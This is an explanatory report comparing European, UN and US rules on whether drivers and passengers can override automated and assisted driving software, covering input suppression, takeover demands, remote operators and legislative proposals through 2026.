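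Paragraph 6.3.6 of Regulation 157 departs furthest from the rules for assisted driving. It allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input on any control if the system has detected that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. Under Regulation 171, which covers assisted driving, the driver can override any function that holds back their acceleration, but Regulation 157 gives the driver no equivalent way to override the suppression. Its introduction still states that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time", which can't be literally true given paragraph 6.3.6.

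### A startled driver pulls the wheel

Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway, in a country that lets the driver watch a film while the system drives. A lorry sounds its horn. The driver grabs the wheel and steers left, towards a car alongside.

The system should already have detected the other car, since Regulation 157 requires it to detect vehicles beside it. The driver's pull on the wheel must first exceed the steering threshold to have any effect. Because the driver was looking at a screen, the manufacturer may require a firmer pull than from a driver watching the road, so a brief jerk might do nothing.

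If the pull passes the threshold, the system may suppress it only if the collision risk is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the crash. For example, two cars, each 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, might be exactly side by side in the middle of adjacent 3.5 m lanes, with a gap of 1.7 m between them. If the pull accelerates the driver's car toward the other at 3 m/s², they touch after √(2 × 1.7 / 3), or about 1.1 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² for that long would drop the driver's car back by only 2.8 m, and it needs 4.5 m to get clear. The risk is therefore imminent, and the system may weaken or ignore the pull.

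If the system suppresses the driver's pull on the wheel, it also stays on. For a moment the wheel has no effect, and the software keeps the car in its lane. Without 6.3.6, the same pull would have switched the system off, and someone who had been watching a film two seconds earlier would have been in sole control of a car about to hit another. When the left lane is empty, the pull does switch the system off under the regulation, and the startled driver is in control.

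Suppression clearly helps in this example, but the clause is optional, so a manufacturer could let the pull through and still comply. Suppression also relies on the sensors. If the driver had pulled left to avoid a fallen ladder that the software had missed, the system might block the swerve because of the car alongside and drive into the ladder. Panicked grabs are probably more common than swerves around something the sensors missed, though this is a guess.

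A related clause covers emergency manoeuvres, in which the system brakes hard or swerves to avoid a crash. The system may then delay switching off until the danger has passed, even if the driver does something that would normally deactivate it.

These clauses weaken the usual argument for holding the driver responsible. It is hard to blame a driver for failing to override a system that would have cancelled the attempt, or for the path the car took after the software blocked their steering input.

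### The transition demand and the minimum risk manoeuvre

An automated lane keeping system must detect when it needs to hand control back to the driver. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the transition demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. For an unforeseen event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

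The United Nations sets two fixed times. The demand must escalate within four seconds, and the minimum risk manoeuvre may not begin until at least ten seconds after the demand started. The system should then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². For a car that holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since the demand began | What happens | Distance travelled |
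|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Visual warning with a sound or vibration; films and games on the car's screens stop | 0 m |
| By 4 s | Stronger warning, including vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Minimum risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Car is stationary | 524 m |

The system keeps driving throughout, and it may slow down while it waits. The driver can end the sequence by overriding the system while holding the wheel, or just by taking hold of the wheel while attentive and not, for example, still looking at a phone.

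When a driver is unresponsive, an assisted driving system may take up to 18 seconds to begin stopping the vehicle, and possibly no one is watching the road during that time. An automated driving system, by contrast, must still avoid collisions during a transition demand, when it asks the driver to take over.

After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin immediately, so the driver is not guaranteed the ten seconds. The system may also be unable to meet its normal requirements, which the regulation allows in these cases. The driver may therefore have the least time to take over when the software is least able to help, although the system must still aim for a safe handover.

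The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The driver counts as available only if they have met at least two criteria, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if that lasts 15 seconds, it must start a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after meeting the criteria could therefore travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car began to stop, which is almost 2 km at 130 km/h. That would be alarming in an assisted driving system, and it is tolerable here only if the software can handle everything that comes up in that distance.

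The manoeuvre must end with the car stopped in the place that minimises the risk in the circumstances. If the system can't change lanes, the car may stop in its own lane on a motorway. The system then switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until they restart the car.

### Vehicles in which nobody is driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the next step up in automation. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Some of these are "dual mode" vehicles with a driver's seat, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so the person in that seat cannot take over while the vehicle is moving. There is no transition demand to answer, and the regulation drops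 the requirement to monitor whether a driver is available.

When the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, or can no longer drive because of a fault, it must stop by itself in the safest possible place. The Commission calls this stationary state a minimal risk condition.

Passengers must have a way to request that stop. The software still determines where and how to stop, so the request is more like pulling the emergency handle on a train than pressing a brake pedal. At 50 km/h, braking at the target maximum of 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds and 24 m. A passenger who notices a cyclist two seconds away therefore has to rely on the system's own emergency braking, which may be harder. The request is more useful for slower problems, such as a fire, an illness or a vehicle that is plainly going the wrong way. After an emergency stop, power-operated doors must unlock automatically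 as soon as that is safe, and there must be a way out.

A manufacturer may include on-board or remote operators in its safety concept. They can switch the system on or off, request a stop, change the itinerary or, while the vehicle is stationary, confirm a manoeuvre that the software has proposed. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, they can ask the system to move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h. Under the definitions, neither kind of operator drives the vehicle, and the system continues to perform the driving task.

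If the safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must be able to call the operator through an audio and video link, and the vehicle needs cameras showing its interior and surroundings. Staff may drive the vehicle manually for maintenance or to move it after it has stopped, at no more than 6 km/h unless it is a dual mode vehicle. They may do this from outside the vehicle with a remote control, provided they stay within 10 m and in direct line of sight.

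Under this wording, operators are not legally drivers, but their job is still difficult. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined what should happen after an automated private car has stopped. They collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including flash ice and violent passengers, and found little in the rules about what comes next. The Commission requires only that the vehicle stay where it is until its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone, and leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. There is no guidance for cases where the cause can't be removed and somebody has to get the vehicle off the road.

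Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes, because long quiet periods are broken by sudden, complicated demands, possibly involving several vehicles and incomplete data. They rely on constructed scenarios and earlier research, so they can't show how often errors happen. Still, moving the human from the driver's seat to a control room seems to leave much of the original problem unsolved. Operators do deal mostly with stationary vehicles, where a slow response is less likely to kill anyone.

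Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit first for automated valet parking and added technical rules for it. While parking itself, the car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in its path.

Testers must check that people can override or deactivate the parking system from both outside and inside the car. In the inside test, someone operates the driving controls while the car is moving. The driving task must then continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", so the manufacturer largely determines what the intervention does. The manufacturer also remains solely responsible for compliance with the parking rules, even if another company runs the car park. It answers to the approval authority for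 this, but the provision does not settle who compensates the owner of a damaged car.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for a general set of rules for automated driving systems under two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, and they approved the rules unanimously. Under that agreement the rules are UN Regulation No 185, and when one country that applies the regulation approves a vehicle, the others accept the approval. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, approved the same rules as Global Technical Regulation No 26 under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

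Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would apply in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure doesn't allow that.

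By contrast, a favourable vote formally establishes the global technical regulation, and each country is then expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that can't do so gives written notice with its reasons. The June vote therefore created no immediate duty for manufacturers selling cars in America.

The new rules cover far more than motorway lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) lists cars, buses, vans, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles. WAM reports that the forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they work for automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. Without a steering wheel or pedals, an occupant cannot override the vehicle in the ordinary sense, and any human influence has to go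 through a request to the software or a remote operator.

The rules distinguish between features that may rely on a "fallback user", a person the system can ask to take over, and features that never do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE asked in April for the accompanying guidance to make clear that having a fallback user doesn't change the standard for stopping. Both kinds of feature should aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it.

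#### Switching off becomes a procedure

Under Regulation 157, a driver who holds the wheel and steers or brakes hard enough normally switches the system off at once. Regulation 185 has a deactivation procedure in which the system checks whether the user is "suitably engaged". The drafters were still arguing about this procedure after the vote, and in autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted change requests, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

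One proposal aims to prevent readers from misinterpreting the text as requiring the system to begin deactivation whenever the user asks, which it warns could happen. For features that don't need a fallback user, the procedure would begin only if the system can establish that the user is available to drive. Another proposal would require the system to respond to every deactivation request. The two are compatible because the system could respond by refusing. If the user still isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, the system would cancel the procedure and either stop the vehicle or, if the user had started the procedure, continue driving.

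There is a good case for this in a driverless vehicle, where the person pressing the button may be drunk, just awake or a child. The case is weaker when a competent adult has noticed the software doing something dangerous and must meet that software's conditions before taking over.

The sponsors also want the system to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and to be able to increase it again, or take back full control, if the vehicle is not being driven safely. This goes well beyond Regulation 157, whose suppression clause covers a particular input that is about to cause a crash. Work on a clause about suppressing controls in the new rules had begun by June 2025, when China proposed changes to it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

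A gradual handover is probably safer than an abrupt one, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. If a car hits something halfway through, the person and the software may have been sharing the steering. The same sponsors point out that the existing text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation procedure begins. They also want the car to suspend films and other distractions at that point, as Regulation 157 already requires when a transition demand starts.

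It is also unresolved whether an automated system may hand over to an assisted one. Regulation 157 forbids an automatic switch to any function that continues to steer or control speed. In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed allowing such a fallback, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the subjects for the next phase of work. The fallback would avoid some unnecessary stops, but it would also move people from having no duty to watch the road to having full responsibility for a car that is still steering itself, and they might easily miss the change.

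#### The safety case

Regulation 157 contains many fixed numbers, such as the ten seconds before a minimum risk manoeuvre. The new rules depend more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

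This is a reasonable way to regulate such different vehicles, since no single takeover time would suit both a private car on a motorway and a shuttle without a driver's seat. However, outsiders will find compliance harder to check. Anyone with the car's logs can see whether ten seconds passed, but it takes judgement to decide whether a manufacturer's argument about its users was good enough, and the approval authority has to be able to challenge that argument. In September the UK listed some requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. In October Japan added that some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, which makes it hard to see why the vehicle did something or to find the cause of a crash.

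Remote staff are also a subject for further work. The UK has proposed separating remote assistance, in which the system keeps driving and a person supplies information, from remote driving, in which the person performs the driving task. It also suggested possible new requirements for what the vehicle should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The distinction between the two roles matters for accountability because a remote driver controls the vehicle's movements, while a remote assistant may have very little control over them.

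### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Depending on the circumstances, these people must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Software that drives a car looks like an obvious candidate for the high-risk category.

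Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by certain older safety laws from all but a few of the Act's provisions, and those laws include the EU's type-approval law and its general vehicle safety law. A driver whose pull on the wheel had no effect therefore could not use Article 14 against the carmaker. The Act does apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which does not include driving a vehicle.

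Article 14 can still affect vehicles indirectly. The AI Act amended both vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Regulation 2022/1426 is one such set of rules, so a later revision could add a stronger duty of oversight.

"Take into account" is a fairly weak obligation, however. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Commission could reasonably conclude that a passenger's stop request and a remote operator are enough for a driverless shuttle, and that letting passengers take the controls would make the shuttle more dangerous. The UN is considering AI separately. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system covering training data, model development, testing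 and later changes. The proposal would regulate how the company works but would not give people in the car any new way to intervene.

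## United States rules and how they differ from Europe's

No federal rule in the United States requires a manufacturer to let drivers override software that steers a car or controls its speed. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts but do not specifically regulate lane-centring or adaptive cruise control. After investigating two fatal crashes, the NTSB recommended in March 2026 that NHTSA write safety regulations for cars with assisted driving systems. NHTSA had not responded by mid-year, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review of new and proposed rules by the law firm Covington.

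American drivers can generally override these systems anyway. Manufacturers design them to yield when the driver steers or presses a pedal, presumably because few people would buy a car that resisted their inputs. Four federal standards written for other purposes also protect some aspects of the driver's control.

### What the nearest standards protect

Standard 135, on brakes, comes closest. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a foot control for the main brakes and prohibits any switch that disables the anti-lock system. The car must also be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m, an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s², when the driver pushes the pedal with no more than 500 N. A driver who brakes hard will therefore slow the car. But the standard doesn't regulate what speed-control software does afterwards,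 so the software could accelerate again as soon as the driver lifts their foot. The original version of UN Regulation 171 prohibited this.

Standard 124 requires a light vehicle's throttle to return to idle within one second when the driver releases the accelerator pedal, according to FindLaw's *Standard No. 124; Accelerator control systems*. The same applies if part of the accelerator control system breaks or becomes disconnected. NHTSA says the purpose is to let drivers bring a faulty car to a controlled stop, whatever technology connects the pedal to the engine. However, the standard's definition of idle allows for devices that set the throttle, such as cruise control. The standard didn't prevent the acceleration at Mountain View, which the cruise control commanded.

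Standard 126 requires electronic stability control, which compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going and, in a skid, brakes individual wheels to bring the car back toward the driver's path. Manufacturers may fit an off switch. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA's 2026 rulemaking agenda, the standard "assumes the presence of a human driver using a steering wheel". The standard doesn't give the driver priority over a motor that turns the same wheel. A sensor that measures the wheel's angle gives the same reading whether a hand or a motor turned it.

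Standard 127 will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA adopted it in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The agency plans to revise the starting date and the tests, according to Sidley. As the standard stands, the system must avoid touching a stationary car from any test speed up to 80 km/h, even if the driver never brakes.

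The standard is unusually strict about switching the system off. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* bars manufacturers from providing a control that puts the braking into a mode in which it would fail the requirements. The exceptions cover police vehicles, low-range four-wheel drive, towing, and times when another active system interferes with the braking. The last exception is loosely worded, but NHTSA may run the tests with cruise control in any setting, so a manufacturer could hardly use the exception to suspend emergency braking whenever cruise control is on.

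A driver may also want to interrupt a single intervention without turning the system off. Standard 127 neither requires nor forbids this. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning and steers almost straight, so no test covers a driver who presses the accelerator to the floor because the car is braking unnecessarily. Instead, the standard limits false braking. When the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, the system may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking.

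Under European rules, drivers can switch automatic emergency braking off, and carmakers must let them interrupt it while it is acting. Most American cars built from September 2029 will have no off switch, and manufacturers will decide whether drivers can interrupt unwanted braking. The American rule better protects people from drivers who would switch the system off out of irritation, but the European rule is better for a driver whose car brakes for no reason.

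### The brake-throttle override proposal

NHTSA once proposed an override rule of its own. In August 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus ES 350 near San Diego, and the car accelerated out of control and crashed, killing four people. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals.

A stuck accelerator can kill even though a car's brakes can normally overpower its engine. Many petrol cars use engine vacuum to boost the driver's push on the brake pedal, and an engine at full throttle produces very little vacuum. A driver who pumps the brakes uses up the stored vacuum and then has to push much harder. A brake-throttle override cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, so the brakes don't have to work against the engine.

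NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012) proposed to require manufacturers to install brake-throttle override on vehicles of up to 10,000 lb (4,536 kg) with electronic throttles, and to show that it worked when the accelerator failed to release. NHTSA wanted a normal press of the brake to be enough to stop the vehicle.

Manufacturers generally supported the aim but asked for clearer test conditions, including the speed, pedal positions and required stopping distance. Some drivers objected that the feature would interfere with techniques that use both pedals at once, such as heel-and-toe gear changes. Others thought it unnecessary because pressing the brake hard enough would stop the car anyway.

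NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) withdrew a proposal to require brake-throttle override. By model year 2018, manufacturers had voluntarily fitted the feature to every light vehicle on sale in the United States, and NHTSA didn't expect any of them to remove it. Safety advocates disagreed that voluntary adoption solved the problem, according to The Truth About Cars' *Feds Pull a U-turn on Mandatory Brake-Throttle Override* (2019).

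NHTSA was probably right that a rule would have changed little in the cars then on sale. But without one, a manufacturer could weaken the function in a later software update without breaching any standard, and NHTSA would have to show that the change was a safety defect.

The proposal also covered a driver pressing the brake and accelerator at the same time, not a conflict between the driver and driving software. It would have made no difference in the Katy crash unless the driver had pressed the brake as well as the accelerator.

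NHTSA's second reason for withdrawing the wider proposal, which also covered electronic faults, was that throttle software had become too closely integrated with the car's other electronics for the agency to write a practical test for its failures. That is a fair objection to a general rule on software faults, and it would apply even more strongly to driving software. It is a much weaker objection to an override rule, because a tester can turn the wheel or press a pedal and measure what the car does.

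### Defects and recalls

NHTSA has no override rule, so it relies mainly on its authority over defects. Manufacturers must recall vehicles whose defects create an unreasonable risk to safety and fix those defects free of charge. For software, the fix may be an update sent to the car.

NHTSA learns about problems from owners' complaints and from crash reports, which a standing order requires companies to file for crashes involving automated and assisted driving systems. It then usually opens a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a deeper engineering analysis and a recall. In May 2026, for example, it opened an evaluation of the automated driving company Avride after reviewing crash reports and video footage, according to Covington. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. If a manufacturer refuses, the agency may have to prove its case in court.

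NHTSA's power over defects can reach further than an override rule. In 2016 guidance, the agency told manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse. It warned that a system may be defective if it lets drivers give up control but doesn't account for their being distracted when they have to take it back. Under that reasoning, a car with a working override could still be defective because its drivers are unlikely to use it in time.

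US regulators have more difficulty proving that a system is too hard to override. If a European car needs 80 N at the steering wheel to override its lane-keeping, a tester can measure the force and compare it with the 50 N limit. NHTSA has no such limit, so it would have to show that requiring 80 N poses an unreasonable risk, and the most persuasive evidence would be crashes.

### When software counts as the driver

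Many federal standards refer to a "driver", which NHTSA's regulations define as the person sitting immediately behind the steering control. In November 2015 Google asked how this applied to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google argued that giving passengers these controls could be dangerous because they might try to override the software's decisions.

NHTSA told Google in February 2016 that if nobody in the car could drive it, the software counted as the "driver" under the safety standards. The car could then meet some standards by sending the software the information they required the driver to receive. But it still couldn't meet the brake standard, which required the driver to work the brakes with a foot control. NHTSA said Google would need an exemption or a change to that rule.

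The letter only interpreted federal equipment standards. It didn't make Google or its software legally responsible for a traffic offence or a crash.

### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

The law still requires the foot control ten years later. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the existing brake standard applies until a final rule replaces it. The requirements have already affected what companies build. Transport Topics (2026) reports that General Motors ended work in 2024 on its Origin, a vehicle without certain manual controls, partly because of regulatory uncertainty.

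A company can apply for an exemption instead. NHTSA must generally find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that met the standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards and received it in July 2026. The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*).

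Tesla didn't apply, and instead certified its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day into whether Tesla had properly certified about 1,000 of the cars, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026), which cites Reuters. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, and no outcome had emerged by early December. Meanwhile, Tesla expanded to Dallas and planned to start in Miami on 10 December, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉 Cybercab 合规路径将明确*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026) counted 463 Cybercabs on Texas's register on 25 October.

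The Cybercab shows how much US self-certification depends on the manufacturer's own reading of the rules. In Europe, Tesla would have had to settle with an approval authority whether the car complied before carrying paying passengers.

NHTSA may soon make the dispute less important. In 2026 it proposed changes to six standards for vehicles that only software can drive. Under the proposals, these vehicles would no longer need a gear display for the driver, windscreen wipers and demisters, or hand controls for the indicators. The tyre information label, which now goes on the "driver's side", would go on the left. According to IT之家, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that final rules would come soon. None was in force in early December.

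The June proposal on brakes matters most for override. It would stop requiring a foot pedal in vehicles without manual driving controls but keep the required stopping distances, which testers would measure from the moment the software transmits its braking command. The braking control would have to be on board, so a vehicle that could receive braking commands only from outside would not comply. Google argued in 2015 that passengers could press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the software, and Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the same argument for removing it.

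That argument is reasonable if the software drives well, but the brake standard can't establish that it does. NHTSA calls whether the brakes act appropriately in a given situation "an independent question". Its planned tests of how well automated systems drive are only at the pre-rule stage, according to Sidley, although the agency has begun trials of intersection scenarios with several companies. NHTSA is therefore close to removing the requirement for human controls without a standard for how well the software drives.

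The change would also remove an existing check. A company that needs an exemption has to persuade NHTSA that its vehicle is safe enough, and it can deploy only a limited number. Under the revised standards, the company could certify a compliant vehicle itself and build as many as it liked. NHTSA would then depend on its defect powers if the software drove badly.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require passenger vehicles built only for driverless operation to let occupants command a safe stop and then get out. Federal standards could no longer require manual controls in vehicles that met this condition. As with a passenger's stop request under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the software would still carry out the stop.

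The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for every automated driving system and give it to NHTSA on request. This would bring American law closer to UN Regulation 185, but manufacturers would not need an authority's approval before sale. A Level 3 system would have to give the person in the driver's seat enough time to take over safely, though the bill does not specify how many seconds.

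Federal law generally forbids manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. In cars that still have a steering wheel, another clause of the bill would let them temporarily disable or alter the human driving controls, for safety reasons, while an automated driving system capable of the whole driving task is engaged. UN Regulation 157 allows a system to suppress a driver's input only when that input is creating an imminent risk of collision. The American clause contains no such limit, so a manufacturer might justify locking the wheel for an entire motorway journey.

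This could cause trouble at Level 3, where, under the bill, the person in the driver's seat is expected to respond to an evident failure as well as to a request from the system. If the software fails without detecting the failure, the driver may notice it and find that the wheel does nothing. A failing system arguably isn't "capable" of driving, so the manufacturer would lose the legal exception at that moment, but the driver still couldn't steer.

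A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, the last action listed on FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The subcommittee's chair had offered a replacement text, so the details may have changed. An industry group that represents Waymo and carmakers supports the bill, and unions oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

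The bill is unlikely to pass this year. Congress has considered vehicle automation alongside a large highway bill, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will extend the current highway law and leave the negotiations to the next Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats have gained 47 seats.

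### California's override condition

Some states do require override, within the limits that federal law sets on state vehicle rules. Under California Vehicle Code section 38750, for example, a manufacturer that wants to put autonomous vehicles into public use must certify that the operator can take control in multiple ways, including through the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. The car must then alert the operator that the autonomous technology has disengaged. It must also have an easily accessible mechanism for turning the technology on and off.

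The California condition is less specific than the European rules. It sets no limit on the force a driver must use or the delay before the software yields, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether the steering wheel, brake and accelerator must all work as overrides. It also treats the software as deactivated once the driver takes control, whereas the UN regulations often let the software keep steering after the driver brakes.

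The condition applies only to technology that can drive without a human's active control or monitoring. The statute expressly excludes driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping. Section 38750 therefore requires an override in cars that are supposed to need no correction from a driver, but not in cars that depend on the driver to correct mistakes. Legislators passed the law in 2012, when they probably expected every autonomous car to have someone in the driver's seat.

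Since 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has allowed companies to apply to test and deploy vehicles with no driver inside. The operator of such a vehicle may be whoever causes the technology to engage, possibly an employee miles away without access to the pedals. The department's rules require a communication link with a remote operator, which serves some of the same purpose as an override. The 2026 revision of those rules kept driverless operation legal. The statute's override condition remains law because the department can't repeal it by regulation, but it has little practical meaning for a passenger in the back of a robotaxi.

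The District of Columbia's 2012 law was stricter. It required a driver in the control seat and a manual override that the driver could use at any time.

Texas does not require an automated vehicle to have a brake pedal or steering wheel that a person can use. The vehicle must be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal standards, and be registered and insured. Companies that run driverless vehicles commercially now also need state authorisation, for which they must declare that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails.

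### The same car in the Netherlands and in Texas

The rules differ most for assisted driving, where the driver's ability to intervene matters most.

| | Europe | United States, federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Override of assisted steering | Required, with no more than 50 N | No rule |
| Brake pedal | Must override speed control | Must work the brakes; no rule on the software's response |
| Accelerator override of assisted speed control | Required | No rule |
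| Interrupting emergency braking | Required | No rule |
| Switching emergency braking off | Allowed, through a sequence of actions | Prohibited in cars built from September 2029, with exceptions |
| Driver monitoring in assisted driving | Required | No rule |
| Passenger's stop request in a fully automated vehicle | Required | No rule; the SELF DRIVE Act would require it |
| Check before sale | Authority approves the model | Manufacturer certifies it |

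Suppose a manufacturer builds a car with lane-centring that the driver must supervise with hands on the wheel. In the first version, the driver must apply 80 N at the rim to override the steering, which is 15.2 N·m on a wheel of 0.19 m radius. Many adults could manage this, but some would be slow or need both hands.

In the Netherlands, the manufacturer applies to RDW, which rejects the car because 80 N exceeds the limit in Regulation 171. The manufacturer lowers the force to 40 N and applies again. Sales can begin only once RDW is also satisfied that the brake overrides the speed control and that the car reacts in time when the driver looks away.

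In Texas, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal standards. None of them limits the steering force, so the 80 N version can go on sale immediately. The state's conditions for automated vehicles don't apply, because the driver has to supervise. If owners complain or crash, NHTSA may investigate, and the manufacturer may have to recall the cars to reduce the force.

Advance approval can delay improvements, but it looks clearly better so far. Suppose 100,000 cars each use lane-centring for 20 km a day, or 2 million km in total, and a software update introduces a fault that causes one extra crash per 10 million km, or one every five days. If the fault takes 180 days to find and reverse, it will cause 36 extra crashes, all of which an approval authority might have prevented.

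If the update instead fixes an existing fault of the same size, the cars in Texas get it at once. An equally large fleet in the Netherlands waits 30 days for approval and has six crashes that the update would have prevented. On these invented figures, advance approval reduces total crashes if it stops more than one harmful update for every six useful ones it delays.

The real ratio is unknown and probably varies with the type of fault. RDW would easily catch a stiff steering wheel, but it might miss a steering error that appears only at one motorway fork with worn lane markings. Engineers are more likely to find that error in data from cars on the road, and a quick update is then valuable. The case for advance approval is therefore strongest for things like override force, which are easy to measure and rarely need urgent changes. The United States could adopt a limit on override force without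 approving every software update.

Supporters of self-certification can point to the brake-throttle override, which every manufacturer adopted without a rule. Driver monitoring is a counterexample, because years after cars with assisted steering went on sale, Autopilot could still run for three minutes before its first hands-on warning at Mountain View. This may be because buyers want a car that stops when they brake but are less keen on one that interrupts them for looking at a phone.

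## Laws that decide who counts as the driver

The Vienna Convention leaves it to each country to decide who is legally responsible when a car driven by software runs a red light, and who pays if the car hits someone. In an ordinary car, the human driver or the driver's insurer usually has these duties. When software drives, lawmakers can assign them to different people, and an override may return some of them to the human driver within a fraction of a second.

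These special rules start at Level 3. A person using an assisted driving system is simply the driver.

### Germany keeps the user as driver

Germany allowed Level 3 cars in 2017 by adding sections 1a and 1b to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). Anyone who activates an automated driving system and uses it to control the car still counts as the driver, even with both hands off the wheel. The driver may stop watching the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take back control.

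The driver has to take over when the system issues a transition demand. The driver also has to take over without a demand if they notice that the conditions for the system's intended use no longer hold, or if this is so obvious that they ought to notice. For example, if a system meant only for motorways is still running on a country road, the lack of a demand doesn't excuse the driver's failure to take over.

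In both cases the driver must act *unverzüglich*, which German civil law defines as without culpable delay, a standard that depends on the circumstances rather than a fixed number of seconds. Germany's consumer federation, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, criticised the draft law for similar vagueness in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), objecting that it defined neither a timely takeover request nor intended use. The enacted text still requires only that the request leave the driver a sufficient reserve of time. UN Regulation 157 makes the car wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but a driver who took nine seconds to respond might still have delayed culpably.

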